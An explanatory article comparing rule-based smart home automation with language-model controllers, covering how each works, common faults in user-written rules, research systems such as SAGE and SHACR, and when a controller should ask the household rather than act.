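# Smart home controllers run by language models, compared with rule-based automation: reliability, judgement and assurance

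## How rule-based and language-model home controllers work

A smart home controller is software that operates a house's heating, lights, locks and appliances. For most of its history, this software has followed instructions that someone wrote in advance, such as turning the heating on at six or the porch light on at sunset. Since 2025, Amazon and Google have let large language models control many of the same devices. These models are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Hobbyists have also used them to control homes on open platforms.

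Rule-based automation controls a home through instructions fixed in advance. In a model controller, a language model reads a request and the state of the home, then chooses which device or calendar functions to call. Both can operate the same radiator, but with a rule, a person decided what the radiator should do days or years earlier, whereas a model controller decides when the request arrives.

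### The parts of a connected home

Sensors measure temperature or humidity, or detect whether a door is open. Devices such as heat pumps, lamps and locks act on the home. A hub stores the latest report from each sensor and device, runs the automation software and passes commands along. The hub may be a standalone box, a smart speaker or a small computer running Home Assistant, an open-source platform that a nonprofit foundation owns. Home Assistant calls each sensor, switch or function an entity, and an entity has exactly one state at any moment, such as "on" or "off".

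Matter is the industry standard for describing what devices from different manufacturers can do. Seo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SimuHome*, built a simulated home on Matter's device model to test language-model controllers, and its devices illustrate what a controller has to work with. Matter groups related capabilities into clusters. A cluster has attributes, which hold values, and commands, which trigger actions. SimuHome's thermostat cluster includes the attributes LocalTemperature (the current reading) and OccupiedHeatingSetpoint (the heating target when people are home), and the command SetpointRaiseLower, which raises or lowers the target. An air conditioner combines this cluster with others for power and fan speed.

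Any controller has to send some commands in the right order and allow for delays in their effects. An air conditioner, for example, may have to be on before it accepts a new temperature. A room also takes minutes to warm or cool to a new target, so a controller has to start heating before half past five for the room to be warm by then.

### Rules: trigger, condition, action

A rule has a trigger, usually a condition, and an action. A heating rule might read:

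- Trigger: the time becomes 06:00.
- Condition: it is a weekday and somebody is at home.
- Action: set the living-room heating target to 20 °C.

The trigger is the event that starts the rule. The condition is a test that the software makes only at that moment. The distinction confuses people. Home Assistant's *Understanding automations* gives the example of a rule that turns on the living-room lights when Paulus comes home and it is after sunset. If he comes home before sunset, the rule stops there, and the lights don't come on when the sun goes down later. In the same way, a family that gets back from a night away at ten past six will find the heating still off.

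If the recorded state of the home is the same at six in the morning on two different days, the hub sends the same command on both, because the rule leaves nothing to interpret.

### Template matching in older voice assistants

Voice control adds a step, since software has to get from a spoken sentence to a command. Older assistants did this by template matching: they recognised set phrases and filled in a few expected words. Home Assistant's built-in assistant, Assist, still works this way. Home Assistant's *Recognizing intents from user input* gives this template:

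`(turn | switch) on [the] {area} lights`

The round brackets hold alternatives, the square brackets an optional word, and the curly brackets a slot for a room name. "Turn on kitchen lights" and "switch on the kitchen lights" both match, and the software extracts one piece of data from each, area = kitchen.

Amazon's tools for adding abilities to Alexa have a similar structure. Amazon's *Create the Interaction Model for Your Skill* has a developer list intents (the available actions), their slots, and sample phrases for each. For a single trip-planning intent, *Create Intents, Utterances, and Slots* suggests "i want to visit portland", "i'm driving from seattle to portland" and several more. *Best Practices for Sample Utterances and Custom Slot Type Values* describes the phrases as "hints" that raise the chance of picking the right intent, so Alexa could match a sentence that differed somewhat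 from the samples, but only to an intent that a developer had listed.

A template such as "warm the {area}" might match part of the request "warm the spare room before Zoe arrives on Friday", but it can't look up when Zoe arrives. With some effort, an owner can script answers to particular calendar questions. Home Assistant's *AI agents for the smart home*, from June 2024, includes a script that fetches the day's events and says how many there are, but the script answers only that question, which someone had to anticipate.

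### One request through a model controller

SAGE (Smart Home Agent with Grounded Execution), a 2023 research system from Samsung's AI centre in Montreal, is an early and unusually well-documented model controller. *AIoT Smart Home via Autonomous LLM Agents*, by Rivkin, Hogan and colleagues, describes it as a loop. Ordinary code assembles a prompt, the model's input text, from five pieces: a description of the task, instructions for each available tool, the required answer format, the user's request, and a history of the steps so far. The model replies with a short plan, the name of a tool and an input for that tool. The code runs the tool, adds the result to the history and prompts the model again. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished and gives a final answer.

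Suppose somebody makes the request about Zoe on Monday 7 December 2026. Software first turns the speech into text and assembles a prompt containing the date, the devices the household has made available to the model, and the list of tools. The model has no information about this house except what the prompt contains, so the wording of the list matters. Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents* warns that without a good description the model cannot recognise that a script exists or determine when to use it.

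The model's first reply is a tool call, a structured text command with a function name and arguments. Here it would be a request to list calendar events for 11 December. The model has no direct access to the calendar, so ordinary code reads the command, checks that the arguments have the right form and queries the calendar. The query returns the entry "Zoe arrives, 17:30".

The next prompt contains everything from the previous one plus that entry. The model now asks for the devices and conditions in the spare room, and learns that there is a thermostat and that the room is at 14 °C. It still has to settle on a temperature and a starting time, and the request gave neither. SAGE has a tool that searches the user's past requests for preferences, and another that puts a question to the user. Without such help the model falls back on what is usual. Say it picks 20 °C and an hour and a half. The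 call that follows, simplified and modelled on the scheduling tool in SimuHome, would look like this:

```
schedule_workflow(
  start_time = "2026-12-11 16:00:00",
  steps = [ spare-room thermostat:
            OccupiedHeatingSetpoint = 20 °C ]
)
```

When a model schedules a command for later, the meaning of the reply depends on the system. In SimuHome, the reply confirms only that the job is in the queue. The simulator does not check whether the scheduled commands will work, and if one later fails, the model receives no error. Seo and colleagues built it that way because devices on real platforms can also change state between the scheduling and the event. An immediate command is easier to follow up, since the device or its software can report success or failure while the model's loop is still running. Rivkin and colleagues found that the model could often correct its own request when they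 passed the text of an error back to it.

Once the model has no more tools to call, it writes a sentence telling the user that the spare room will start warming at four on Friday, in time for Zoe at half past five. A speech program reads it out. That sentence is model output, separate from the thermostat's actual state, and the two can differ for mundane reasons. Home Assistant's *Anthropic*, the manual for connecting the platform to the Claude models, warns that if the limit on reply length is low, the model may say it will do something and then not do it.

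SAGE completed 76% of 50 test tasks with GPT-4, the strongest model its designers had, while two simpler ways of using a language model completed about 30%. One put the command and the device states into a single prompt and asked for the changes, and the other followed a fixed series of steps. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of SAGE's loop because, as Rivkin and colleagues acknowledge, neither simpler method had access to the user's preferences or the photographs of the devices that SAGE could consult. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the score is more dated than the design.

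The same loop runs in homes today. Home Assistant's developer documentation describes it almost step for step. The platform collects the tools afresh for each request, checks the model's arguments and returns a result or an error. The sample code allows up to ten rounds before it delivers the answer. Google's advertised commands suggest a similar sequence. In one example from *100 new ways to make your day easier with Gemini for Home* (Alexander, 2026), a user asks which Saturday afternoons are free this month and then has a play date added to the next free one. To do this, a system must read the calendar, use what it finds and write an entry back.

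### Why the same words can bring different actions

A model controller can respond to one sentence in different ways on different days, and there are at least three separate reasons.

Language models choose their words by sampling. At each step the model gives every possible next word, or piece of a word, a score, and software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one. A setting called temperature controls how likely the draw is to pick lower-scoring words. If word *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*). Suppose "20" and "21" are the only candidates for a heating target, and "20" scores one point higher. At a temperature of 1 the model picks "20" about 73% of the time, and at 0.5 about 88%. As the temperature approaches zero it picks "20" every time, at least in theory. Home Assistant lets owners who run a model on their own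 hardware through llama.cpp adjust the temperature. The options it lists for Claude include how much the model may reason, but not temperature.

Setting the temperature to zero does not remove the variation in practice. Rivkin and colleagues ran every SAGE task three times at that setting because results still differed between runs. If 76% is GPT-4's average success rate over the three runs, it failed in about 36 of 150 attempts. Only three tasks failed every time, which accounts for nine of the failures. The other 27 or so, three quarters of the total, were on tasks that the same system completed at least once. One successful trial is therefore weak evidence that such a controller will succeed at the same task again.

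Context is another reason the same request can produce different results. The user's words are only a small part of the prompt, which also contains changing information such as device states, earlier remarks and perhaps stored preferences. Home Assistant ends a chat session after five minutes. If the user says "A bit warmer" soon after a request about the spare room, the model receives both remarks. Once the session has ended, it receives the new remark without the earlier one and has to guess which room the user means. Home Assistant also normally compares a sentence with the owner's fixed sentence triggers before sending it to a model, but skips that check when the user is answering a follow-up question from the model. The same sentence can therefore set off a fixed response at one moment and go to a language model a minute later.

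Providers also make changes. Anthropic retires its older models over time, and Home Assistant then displays a request for the owner to choose a replacement, which may respond differently to the same prompt. A commercial assistant can change without the owner choosing it. Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and fixes*, reported on 25 November that Google's second update of that month had fixed faults in follow-up commands. The update was presumably an improvement, but it also means that a household's tests from October were of a somewhat different product.

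Rules are not immune to updates either, but a rule does not reread its own wording each morning.

### Three uses of a model

How much this variation matters depends on the model's role. In the walk-through above, the model interprets a spoken command. It runs for a few seconds and is then idle until the next request. The person who spoke is usually nearby and can object.

A model can also write a rule that then runs without it. The household might ask for the spare room to warm up ninety minutes before any calendar entry with Zoe's name in it. The model turns this into a trigger, a condition and an action, and ordinary software runs the rule from then on. Any misunderstanding lasts until somebody notices it, but people can read the rule to check it, and it will do the same thing each time. Google sells this ability, and *Gemini for Home*, the company's launch announcement for its new assistant,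 gives the example of a user asking for an automation that turns on the porch lights and locks the front door every day at sunset.

SAGE falls partway between these two uses. If a user asks it to turn on the lights when the television goes off, it writes a short Python function that tests whether the television is off. A separate program runs this function every few seconds. When the result changes from false to true, the program calls the model with the stored instruction "Turn the lights on". Fixed code therefore checks the condition, but the model still handles the action, which may vary from one run to the next.

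The remaining use is to have the model decide continuously. Rivkin and colleagues considered running SAGE repeatedly with each standing instruction but rejected the idea because it would take too much computation. Home Assistant's developers were more interested. In 2024 they imagined passing every change in the house to a model, which might judge whether it was suspicious for the front door to open at night when everyone was home. They thought it would be hard to write a rule for this that suited everybody. By the following year, a modest version was easy to set up. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) includes a few lines of configuration that send a picture of a chicken coop to a model every five minutes and record the number of birds.

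A language model that controls the heating every five minutes runs 288 times a day. If each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a wrong action, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong action in a day would be about 25%. An error rate that seems negligible for spoken commands may therefore be far too high for continuous heating control, and a reliability figure is of little use without knowing how often the model will run.

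### What the main products offer in late 2026

Google's Gemini for Home replaces the older Google Assistant on the company's speakers and smart displays. The basic voice assistant, which interprets commands, comes with the device, but creating automations by describing them requires a subscription, from $10 a month. Alexander, a product manager at Google, listed the current commands in June 2026, when the company's new Home Speaker went on sale. A user can say that it is a little chilly and ask Gemini to heat things up, or set the thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit and follow with "make it a little warmer". Gemini can also summarise the week's calendar or move volleyball practice by an hour. *From easier entry to smarter savings, here's what's new in Google Home* (Alexander, 2026) announced the update of 17 November, which added keyless entry and better audio alerts and made Gemini faster.

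Amazon (2023) set out its plans for a language-model Alexa two years before the product appeared as Alexa+. Saying "Alexa, I'm cold" would turn up the heating, one sentence could close the blinds and start the vacuum cleaner, and a user could dictate a whole morning routine without opening the app. According to the trade site Forkast, Alexa+ has now replaced the standard Alexa on every supported Echo speaker in the United States.

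Home Assistant leaves more of the design to the owner. By default, its template matcher, Assist, tries each command first and passes only those it cannot match to a language model, so "turn on the kitchen light" never reaches a model but "it's dark in the kitchen, can you help?" does. The model can be a commercial one in the cloud or a smaller one on a computer in the house, and owners who want no model can leave those features off. The release of 2 December 2026 lets an AI assistant do more to manage the system itself, by adding integrations, organising rooms and devices, and examining existing automations and the records of their runs (Releasebot, *Home Assistant Release Notes*, 2026). Administrators control this access and can make it read-only.

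## How rule-based automation fails and how to find the faults

A faulty rule sends the same wrong command whenever the same circumstances recur. This helps with repairs, because a fault that appears every Tuesday is much easier to trace than one that appears in one run out of three. Households often get their rules wrong, so a fair comparison sets a model controller against the rules people actually write.

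People manage simple rules fairly well. *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming* (Huang and Cakmak, 2015) cites an earlier experiment by Ur and colleagues in which users wrote a given set of rules correctly about 80% of the time. Huang and Cakmak ran two online experiments to test whether people knew exactly when their rules would run, which earlier work had not examined. In one, 60 people interpreted rules written by the researchers. In the other, 42 people wrote rules for five situations and then interpreted five more. On some tasks, including the one about heating, most participants made mistakes.

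### The room that was already cold

Take a rule that is meant to keep the living room warm when the family is in:

- Trigger: the living-room temperature falls below 18 °C.
- Condition: somebody is at home.
- Action: turn the heating on.

Suppose a rule turns on the heating when the temperature falls below 18 °C, provided someone is home. If the temperature falls below 18 °C at two in the afternoon while everyone is out, the software checks whether anyone is home and leaves the heating off. When the family returns at half past five, the room is at 15 °C and the heating still doesn't come on. This is because the rule runs only at the moment the temperature drops past 18 °C (an event), not whenever it is below 18 °C (a state). The rule can't run again until the room has warmed above 18 °C and cooled again, which won't happen in January without heating.

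To the occupants this looks like an unreliable thermostat, since the heating works on days when somebody stays in and fails on days when the house is empty. A reader can find the fault by checking, for each trigger, what happens if the change occurs before the condition becomes true. The fault also shows up in a log as any period when the room was below 18 °C, somebody was at home and the heating was off. To fix it, the rule needs a second trigger, somebody arriving, and a second condition, that the room is below 18 °C. More generally, if an action should follow whenever two things are true together, the rule needs a trigger for each of them.

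Missing triggers seem to be common. Nandi and Ernst built a tool that reads a rule's actions and works out which triggers the rule needs. They ran it on 96 rules that users had written for openHAB, another open-source platform, and 80% had too few triggers. These are potential faults. A missing trigger does no harm until something happens that should have set off the rule, so most of those homes may have seemed to work.

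Home Assistant has two similarly named instructions, `wait_for_trigger` and `wait_template`, that behave differently when the condition they wait for is already true. *Programming of Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems*, a study by Anik, Gao and colleagues of requests for help on the platform's forum, describes a morning routine that was supposed to continue once it was light enough outside. Its owner had used `wait_for_trigger`, which waits for the light level to cross the threshold, so if it was already light when the routine reached that line, the routine kept waiting. `wait_template` would have let it continue at once.

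Beginners find it hard to distinguish events, such as arriving home, from states, such as being home. Huang and Cakmak showed 42 participants a rule that turns on the lights if the user arrives home and the time is between 6 and 11 p.m. They then asked what would happen if the user arrived at 5 p.m. Only 24 correctly answered that the lights would stay off. Eight expected the lights to come on at 6 p.m., and ten expected them to come on at any time between 6 and 11 p.m.

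Participants did worse at writing such rules. One task was to write a rule that would send an email on days when they got to work by 9:00 am. Half of them used the trigger "If I arrive at work and it turns 9:00 am", which would almost never run because they would have to arrive at exactly 9:00. Twelve of the 42 participants wrote a rule that would work.

None of these participants had used IFTTT, the popular rule-writing service on which the researchers modelled their interface, and about half had never programmed. The rates therefore describe newcomers, and practice presumably helps. Still, ten years later, Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro (2025) say in *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible* that non-programmers frequently confuse events with states.

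### Heating that nothing turns off

Some actions end by themselves, as when a coffee machine brews a pot and stops. Others, such as turning on a light or changing a heating target, leave the device in its new state until something else changes it. Huang and Cakmak call these sustained actions.

In their heating task, the thermostat had to be off as much as possible, but set to 72 °F (about 22 °C) whenever it was below 40 °F (about 4 °C) outside. Of the 42 participants, 33 wrote the rule that sets the thermostat to 72 °F in cold weather, but only six of them also wrote the rule that turns it off again. Under the other 27 participants' rules, the thermostat would have stayed at 72 °F from the first cold night until somebody noticed.

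Wording probably contributes to this. Given a rule to turn the lights on at six, 39 of the 42 understood that it would not turn them off. Given a rule to set the thermostat to 75 °F if it was snowing, 15 expected the heating to go off when the snow stopped. Snow has an obvious end, so it's natural to assume the heating will end with it.

If a rule turns the heating up and nothing turns it back down, the system gives no error message. The empty house stays warm, and the heating bill eventually shows the extra use. The fault can be found in the rules by listing every action that leaves a device in a new state, along with what ends that state. Sometimes a person ends it, so no second rule is needed. In a log, the fault appears as a heating target that stays high through hours of mild weather.

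The rule that switches a device off again also needs a carefully chosen threshold. If the heating comes on below 4 °C and goes off above 4 °C, an outdoor temperature that hovers around 4 °C will switch it on and off repeatedly. Engineers prevent this by leaving a gap between the thresholds, such as on below 4 °C and off above 6 °C, which they call hysteresis.

### Rules that work alone and fail together

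Rules that are each correct can still conflict with one another. Suppose a morning rule sets the living room to 20 °C at six, and an energy-saving rule sets it to 16 °C whenever nobody has moved there for half an hour. If the room has been empty since half past five, both rules apply at six, and the temperature depends on which command arrives last. The household sees the target change for no apparent reason, and the log shows two rules writing different values to the same thermostat.

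Software can look for conflicts between rules by checking every pair. A home with *n* rules has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 rules make 190, which a computer can check easily but a person would find tedious. For each pair, the program checks whether both rules act on the same device, set different values, and could run in the same circumstances. Without the last condition, it would flag every sensible pair of rules that turns heating on when it's cold and off when it's warm.

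Some rules conflict through their physical effects on a room. *SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) gives the example of a heater that warms a room until another rule opens a motorised window. The window cools the room, the heater comes on again, and the cycle repeats. A program that looks only for contradictory commands misses this conflict because the two rules control different devices. The conflict is easy to see in a log, where the heater and window alternate and the temperature rises and falls.

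Longer chains of rules can be dangerous. In another of their examples, a robot vacuum cleaner starts on schedule and sets off the motion sensor in the hall. A second rule marks the apartment as occupied when the sensor detects motion, and a third unlocks the front door when the apartment is marked as occupied during the day. The door therefore unlocks while nobody is home. The rules don't include the fact that the vacuum cleaner can set off the sensor, so somebody has to supply it before any check can use it.

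The SHACR system supplies such facts. It stores the home's rooms, devices, sensor readings and rules as a graph, a network of labelled points and links. The most important links record physical effects, for example that running the vacuum cleaner affects the motion sensor, or that a heater affects the room's temperature. A database query fetches the part of the graph for one apartment, and a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, searches it for conflicts, explains each one and proposes a repair. The model may suggest changing a rule's trigger, condition, action or priority, but may not delete rules or invent devices. The system changes nothing until the user approves, and then checks the two rules involved again.

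Marghalani and colleagues tested conflict detection on 203 rules in 70 simulated apartments, adapting the rules from public collections and official documentation. By their count, 88 of the rules were involved in a conflict. They compared SHACR, with and without worked examples in the prompt, with the same model given only the text of the rules, and with their own reconstructions of two older checkers, IoTC² and VISCR, which use no language model. The F1 score in the last column combines the share of flagged rules that were in conflict with the share of conflicting rules that the method found. A perfect score is 1.

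| Method | Conflicted rules found (of 88) | False alarms (of 115) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISCR | 33 | 14 | 0.49 |
| IoTC² | 38 | 14 | 0.54 |
| Claude, rule text only | 42 | 14 | 0.59 |
| Claude, rule text only, seven examples | 53 | 19 | 0.66 |
| SHACR | 70 | 20 | 0.79 |
| SHACR, seven examples | 79 | 0 | 0.95 |

The most informative comparison is between SHACR and the same model without the graph. The model missed 46 conflicted rules when it had only their text and 18 when it also had the graph's physical links. This is good evidence that a checker needs information about the home as well as the rules, at least with a model from 2025.

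The 0.95 deserves less weight. Four of the seven examples addressed the kinds of false alarm that SHACR had raised on this same set of rules, and Marghalani and colleagues call the absence of false alarms "likely optimistic in the wild". The apartments were also small and averaged about three rules each, whereas an enthusiast may have dozens. In a real home, the result would depend on whether anyone had recorded that the vacuum cleaner goes through the hall.

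SHACR was weakest at detecting conflicts that arise through a shared condition such as temperature or light, like the one between the heater and the window. When given no examples, it found 16 of 31. The evaluation measured only detection and gave no success rate for repairs. The check after a repair looks for contradictory commands to a shared device. The conflict between the heater and the window never involved such commands, so passing the check would not show that the loop had gone.

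### Faults outside the rules

A well-written rule can still act on a bad reading. Anik and colleagues describe an owner who wanted a message when the washing machine had finished, so the rule triggered when power consumption stayed below 0.1 watts for more than two minutes. The power sensor occasionally stopped reporting for a moment, and each time it resumed, the software treated the low value as a new event and sent the message again. The accepted fix was to require that the previous reading also be a number.

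Commands can also fail to reach a device. Another owner's light bulb was due to come on at three in the afternoon but sometimes lost its connection at 2:59 and regained it at 3:02. The rule ran on time but couldn't reach the bulb, so the light stayed off until the next day. Anik and colleagues present a solution that adds a trigger for when the bulb reconnects, with the condition that the time is between three and five. A thermostat that is offline at six in the morning needs the same kind of extra trigger.

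A reader can check what a rule does when a reading is missing or a device doesn't respond. If the rule doesn't cover these cases, that fault can be fixed in advance, even though nobody can tell from the rule when a sensor's battery will die. A sensor that sticks at a plausible value is harder to deal with. If it reports 19 °C all night, a rule that turns the heating on at 18 °C won't run, and the pipes may freeze. The log would show a suspiciously flat line, but comparing the readings with those from a second sensor would reveal the error sooner.

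The software underneath the rules can also fail. In January 2016, some owners of the Nest Learning Thermostat woke up to cold houses. Nest blamed a bug in a December software update. The bug took about two weeks to appear, then drained the thermostat's battery until it could no longer control the heating. Owners had to recharge and restart the device by hand, which didn't help those who were away and relying on it to keep their pipes from freezing.

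No language model was involved in this failure. The house would freeze even if the household's schedule were faultless, because the fault was in code that the owner couldn't read or refuse. A quick test on the day of the update would also have missed it. Conventional software therefore doesn't guarantee a warm house, and a fair comparison has to count failures of this kind against any controller, rule-based or model-run, that depends on such a device.

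A rule can also become wrong when the household changes, even though it still runs as written. A rule that heats the house at six on weekdays is correct until somebody starts working nights, a baby arrives, or the family goes to Spain for a fortnight. The usual sign that a rule needs changing is that people keep undoing what it has done, for example by turning the heating down at ten past six every morning, which will show up in the log. Trace2TAP, a research system that derives rules from logs, proposes a changed rule when users reverse an automation by hand.

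### What inspection can find before use

People can in principle find many of these faults by checking a rule's text before it runs, but neither they nor the common tools are very good at this.

In *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, Brackenbury and colleagues (2019) showed 153 people a series of ready-made rules, half of which contained a bug from one of ten classes. Most of the bug classes made it harder for participants to predict correctly what a rule would do. So a rule can behave the same way every time and still be hard to predict for the person who lives with it. Rereading a rule is a weak check, because the reader may again assume that it does what was intended.

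Automatic checkers found few of the faults in a sample of real Home Assistant automations. Anik and colleagues started with 438 forum threads about automations from March to August 2022 and kept the 190 that included the owner's code and an accepted solution. In 129 of these, the code did not work; in 52, the owner asked how to build something; and in nine, the owner asked how to improve working code. The researchers ran six checkers, including Home Assistant's own, on the 129 faulty pieces of code. Together, the checkers found 14 of the faults and repaired none.

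The six checkers reported only formatting problems, such as misplaced quotation marks or indentation, and their messages could be misleading. Home Assistant's checker described one quotation-mark error as bad indentation. None of the six flagged correctly formatted code that could never work. One owner had written a trigger for a switch changing from "Off" to "On", but the platform records those states as "off" and "on", so the rule never started. Another owner wanted something to happen at night and required the time to be both after sunset and before sunrise. Home Assistant applied both limits to the same calendar day, so no time could satisfy them.

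These numbers don't measure the share of all rules that are faulty, because people post on a forum when they are stuck. General-purpose format checkers unsurprisingly missed errors of logic, so a home's designer can't take "no errors found" to mean that the heating will come on.

Simulation is more promising. A program feeds invented or recorded events to the rules and shows which rules run. *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Rofarello, 2019) describes a tool that lets users step through their rules in this way and highlights possible problems across the whole set. The tool helped people identify and understand faults, but the study was exploratory and had only 15 users. For the cold room, a simulation needs only two events, a fall in temperature followed by somebody coming home.

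Replaying last month's log is an easier version of the same test and uses the household's real comings and goings. The replay can show that a corrected rule would have turned the heating on at half past five, but not how the room would then have warmed, because the heating was off in the recorded month. Finding a loop between a heater and a window therefore requires a model of how the room responds or a supervised trial.

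All of these checks also require information about what the household wants. A rule that turns the heating on, with no matching rule to turn it off, is a mistake in one home but deliberate in another where somebody always turns the heating off at bedtime. In a survey of 447 people about tools that look for suspicious patterns in rules, participants did not necessarily consider the flagged patterns undesirable. The survey also asked people to write general requirements for a checker to enforce, such as "the heating is never on while the window is open". The share who wrote a suitable one ranged from zero in some scenarios to over 90% in others.

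Given a statement of what the household wants, inspection before use can find rules that respond to an event when they should check a state, actions that no rule reverses, conditions that are never true and pairs of rules that directly contradict each other. Finding loops and longer chains also requires a record of how the devices affect one another. The same applies to rules that a language model has written. Dead batteries, bad updates and new working hours only show up in operation, so even carefully checked rules need a log, an alarm for missing readings and a way to turn the heating on by hand.

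## Deciding what the household wants when the request does not say

A controller can follow its instructions perfectly and still leave a room at the wrong temperature, because instructions often don't specify the temperature. For example, the request to warm the spare room before Zoe arrives includes a room and an occasion but no temperature. The judgement problem is that the controller has to choose an action that neither the request nor the settings determine.

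### A cool house with occasional guests

An article from BCS, the British professional body for computing, uses a couple called William and Jenny to illustrate the problem. They care about the environment and keep their house cooler than most people would like, but they turn the heating up for some visitors. They warmed the whole house when an elderly relative stayed for a week after a serious operation, and again when their six-month-old grandchild came for a weekend. For a Valentine's Day dinner William warmed only the dining room, and for a Chinese New Year party they warmed the dining room and the reception rooms. Knowing that it will be 2 °C outside tomorrow night is not enough to decide how warm the dining room should be, because that also depends on who will be there and what the occasion is.

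A person would ask whether anyone is coming. The thermostat's log can't answer that, because it holds the temperatures the couple chose without their reasons. Suppose they set the dining room to 17 °C on nine nights in ten and to 21 °C on the tenth, when they have guests. The average is

0.9 × 17 + 0.1 × 21 = 17.4 °C

and it is right on no night. It is 0.4 degrees too warm for the couple on nine nights and 3.6 degrees too cold for the guests on the tenth. A thermostat that learned the commonest setting instead would choose 17 °C and be right nine times out of ten, but it would fail on every night when the couple wanted something different. A longer log would give a better estimate of how often guests come and still not show whether they are coming tomorrow.

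The article explains the mistake using a distinction from the work of W. Edwards Deming, an American pioneer of quality control. Common-cause variation is part of the ordinary running of a system, such as the half-degree differences between one quiet evening and the next. Special-cause variation comes from outside the routine, as when a relative arrives from hospital. The right response to a special cause is to find out what happened, and a controller that adjusts its routine instead will make things worse. Suppose a thermostat moves its target a quarter of the way towards whatever temperature the couple last chose. One dinner party at 21 °C raises the next night's target from 17 to 18 °C, even though the dining room is then empty. The couple have to turn the heating down on five nights before the target is back within a quarter of a degree of 17 °C.

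Whether a cause counts as special depends partly on what the controller can observe. For example, a thermostat that records only temperatures could not predict a dinner party, but anyone who has seen the invitations could.

### Preferences inferred from habit

Every visit in the vignette raises the temperature, so a thermostat that learns from temperatures alone will run the house warmer than the couple would choose. The article adds that the thermostat would eventually determine their preferences. A simple calculation shows how this could happen, although the claim sounds exaggerated.

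Suppose the thermostat uses the average of the last ten nights as its setting for the next ten. William and Jenny accept that setting on ordinary nights and choose 21 °C when they have guests. The first average is 17.4 °C, so the next ten nights contain nine at 17.4 °C and one at 21 °C, which average 17.76 °C. After ten such rounds the ordinary setting is 19.6 °C, and it keeps rising towards 21 °C. A couple who live at 17 °C on principle would probably notice and turn it down, but people who rarely look at their thermostat might not.

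The thermostat mistakenly treats its own settings as evidence of what people want. Learning only from manual changes would be even worse, because every manual change in this example is to 21 °C. The log needs to record the reason for each setting as well as the temperature.

Language models can help here because they can store a preference in words, along with when it applies. "They warm the dining room to 21 °C when friends come to dinner" is a much better record than "they like the dining room at 21 °C". The model must then turn such records into the right device commands, which *Trust Your Memory* (2026) tests directly. The paper says that some earlier home controllers may have recorded memories of their users but treated them only as background to a request. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (2026) describes IoTGPT, a controller that applies preferences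 learned in one task to others. Its designers acknowledge that it infers the circumstances only from what the user says, so it cannot otherwise detect whether somebody is resting or exercising. Participants used it for about an hour, which is too short for their habits to change.

### What a calendar adds

The BCS article concludes that AI adds no value in William and Jenny's case. That is fair for a thermostat that analyses only temperatures, but a controller run by a language model can also read the calendar, which is where the article says the answer is. In the ten-night example, a controller with the dates of the guests' visits and the couple's two settings would be right every night.

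If the couple began each such entry with the word "Guest", a rule could also use the calendar to set 21 °C on those evenings. The model's advantage is that it can infer from an ordinary entry, such as "neighbours round, 7ish", that there will be company in the reception rooms, so nobody has to adopt a special vocabulary.

The harder question in the article is who Zoe is and whether she is staying. William and Jenny warmed the whole house for a baby and a convalescent, but only a room or two for friends. The entry "Zoe arrives, 17:30" could refer to any of these visitors, or to a piano teacher. A model will still produce a temperature, most likely one that suits a typical guest. An address book or an earlier conversation might identify her. If nothing the model can access does, using a more capable model won't help. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point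 about a request to book a flight to London that gives no budget or preferred time: "No amount of model capability can resolve this ambiguity without external input".

So the claim of no value is too strong, but a controller that reads "Zoe" and sets 20 °C on that basis alone has only part of the answer, and someone in the house knows the rest.

### Acting or asking

A controller that asked about everything would be more trouble than a dial on the wall. A workable rule is to ask when the chance of being wrong, multiplied by the cost of the error, exceeds the cost of interrupting:

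*p* × *L* > *c*

The loss from an error can be measured as the number of questions a household would answer to avoid it, so asking one question counts as a loss of 1. Suppose the model's choice of 20 °C has a 30% chance of being wrong. If Zoe is a healthy friend, an error means that she feels chilly until someone turns the heating up, and the household might answer two questions to avoid that. The expected loss is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which is less than 1, so the controller should act. If Zoe has just had an operation, a cold night could do her real harm. If the household would answer 50 questions to avoid that, the expected loss is 15, and the controller should ask. It could skip the question for the healthy friend whenever it was more than 50% sure of the setting, but for the frail guest it would have to be more than 98% sure.

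The controller usually can't determine which kind of guest is coming. Suppose it estimates a 5% chance that Zoe is frail. The expected loss from setting 20 °C is then 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 15 = 1.32. This is more than the loss from asking, so the controller should ask, even though Zoe would probably be comfortable. With these numbers, it should ask whenever the chance of frailty is above about 3%.

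The controller should also consider actions other than the one that fits its most likely guess. If 22 °C would suit a frail guest, and the wasted energy and stuffiness with a healthy guest would be a loss of only 0.5, the controller should choose 22 °C without interrupting the household. If Zoe might be a baby, no setting would suit every possibility, because babies can overheat.

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research worked out a version of this reasoning for calendars in his 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. The paper describes LookOut, a program that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to make an appointment. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in the details. The option of doing nothing matters when a controller acts without a request. Suppose a missed appointment and an unwanted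 entry each count as a loss of 5, and a question still counts as a loss of 1. If the probability that the user wants the entry is *p*, doing nothing has an expected loss of 5*p* and acting has one of 5(1 − *p*). The program should therefore do nothing below 20%, act above 80% and ask in between. If an unwanted entry counted as a loss of 10, the upper threshold would rise to 90%.

In Horvitz's scheme these drawbacks vary with the circumstances, and an interruption is worse when the user is concentrating on something else. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the timing of an interruption affected how well people did a task. The question about Zoe arises on Monday, but the heating doesn't have to start until four on Friday, so the controller can wait for a quiet moment to ask. LookOut also did less when it had less information. If it couldn't identify a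 day for a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user choose.

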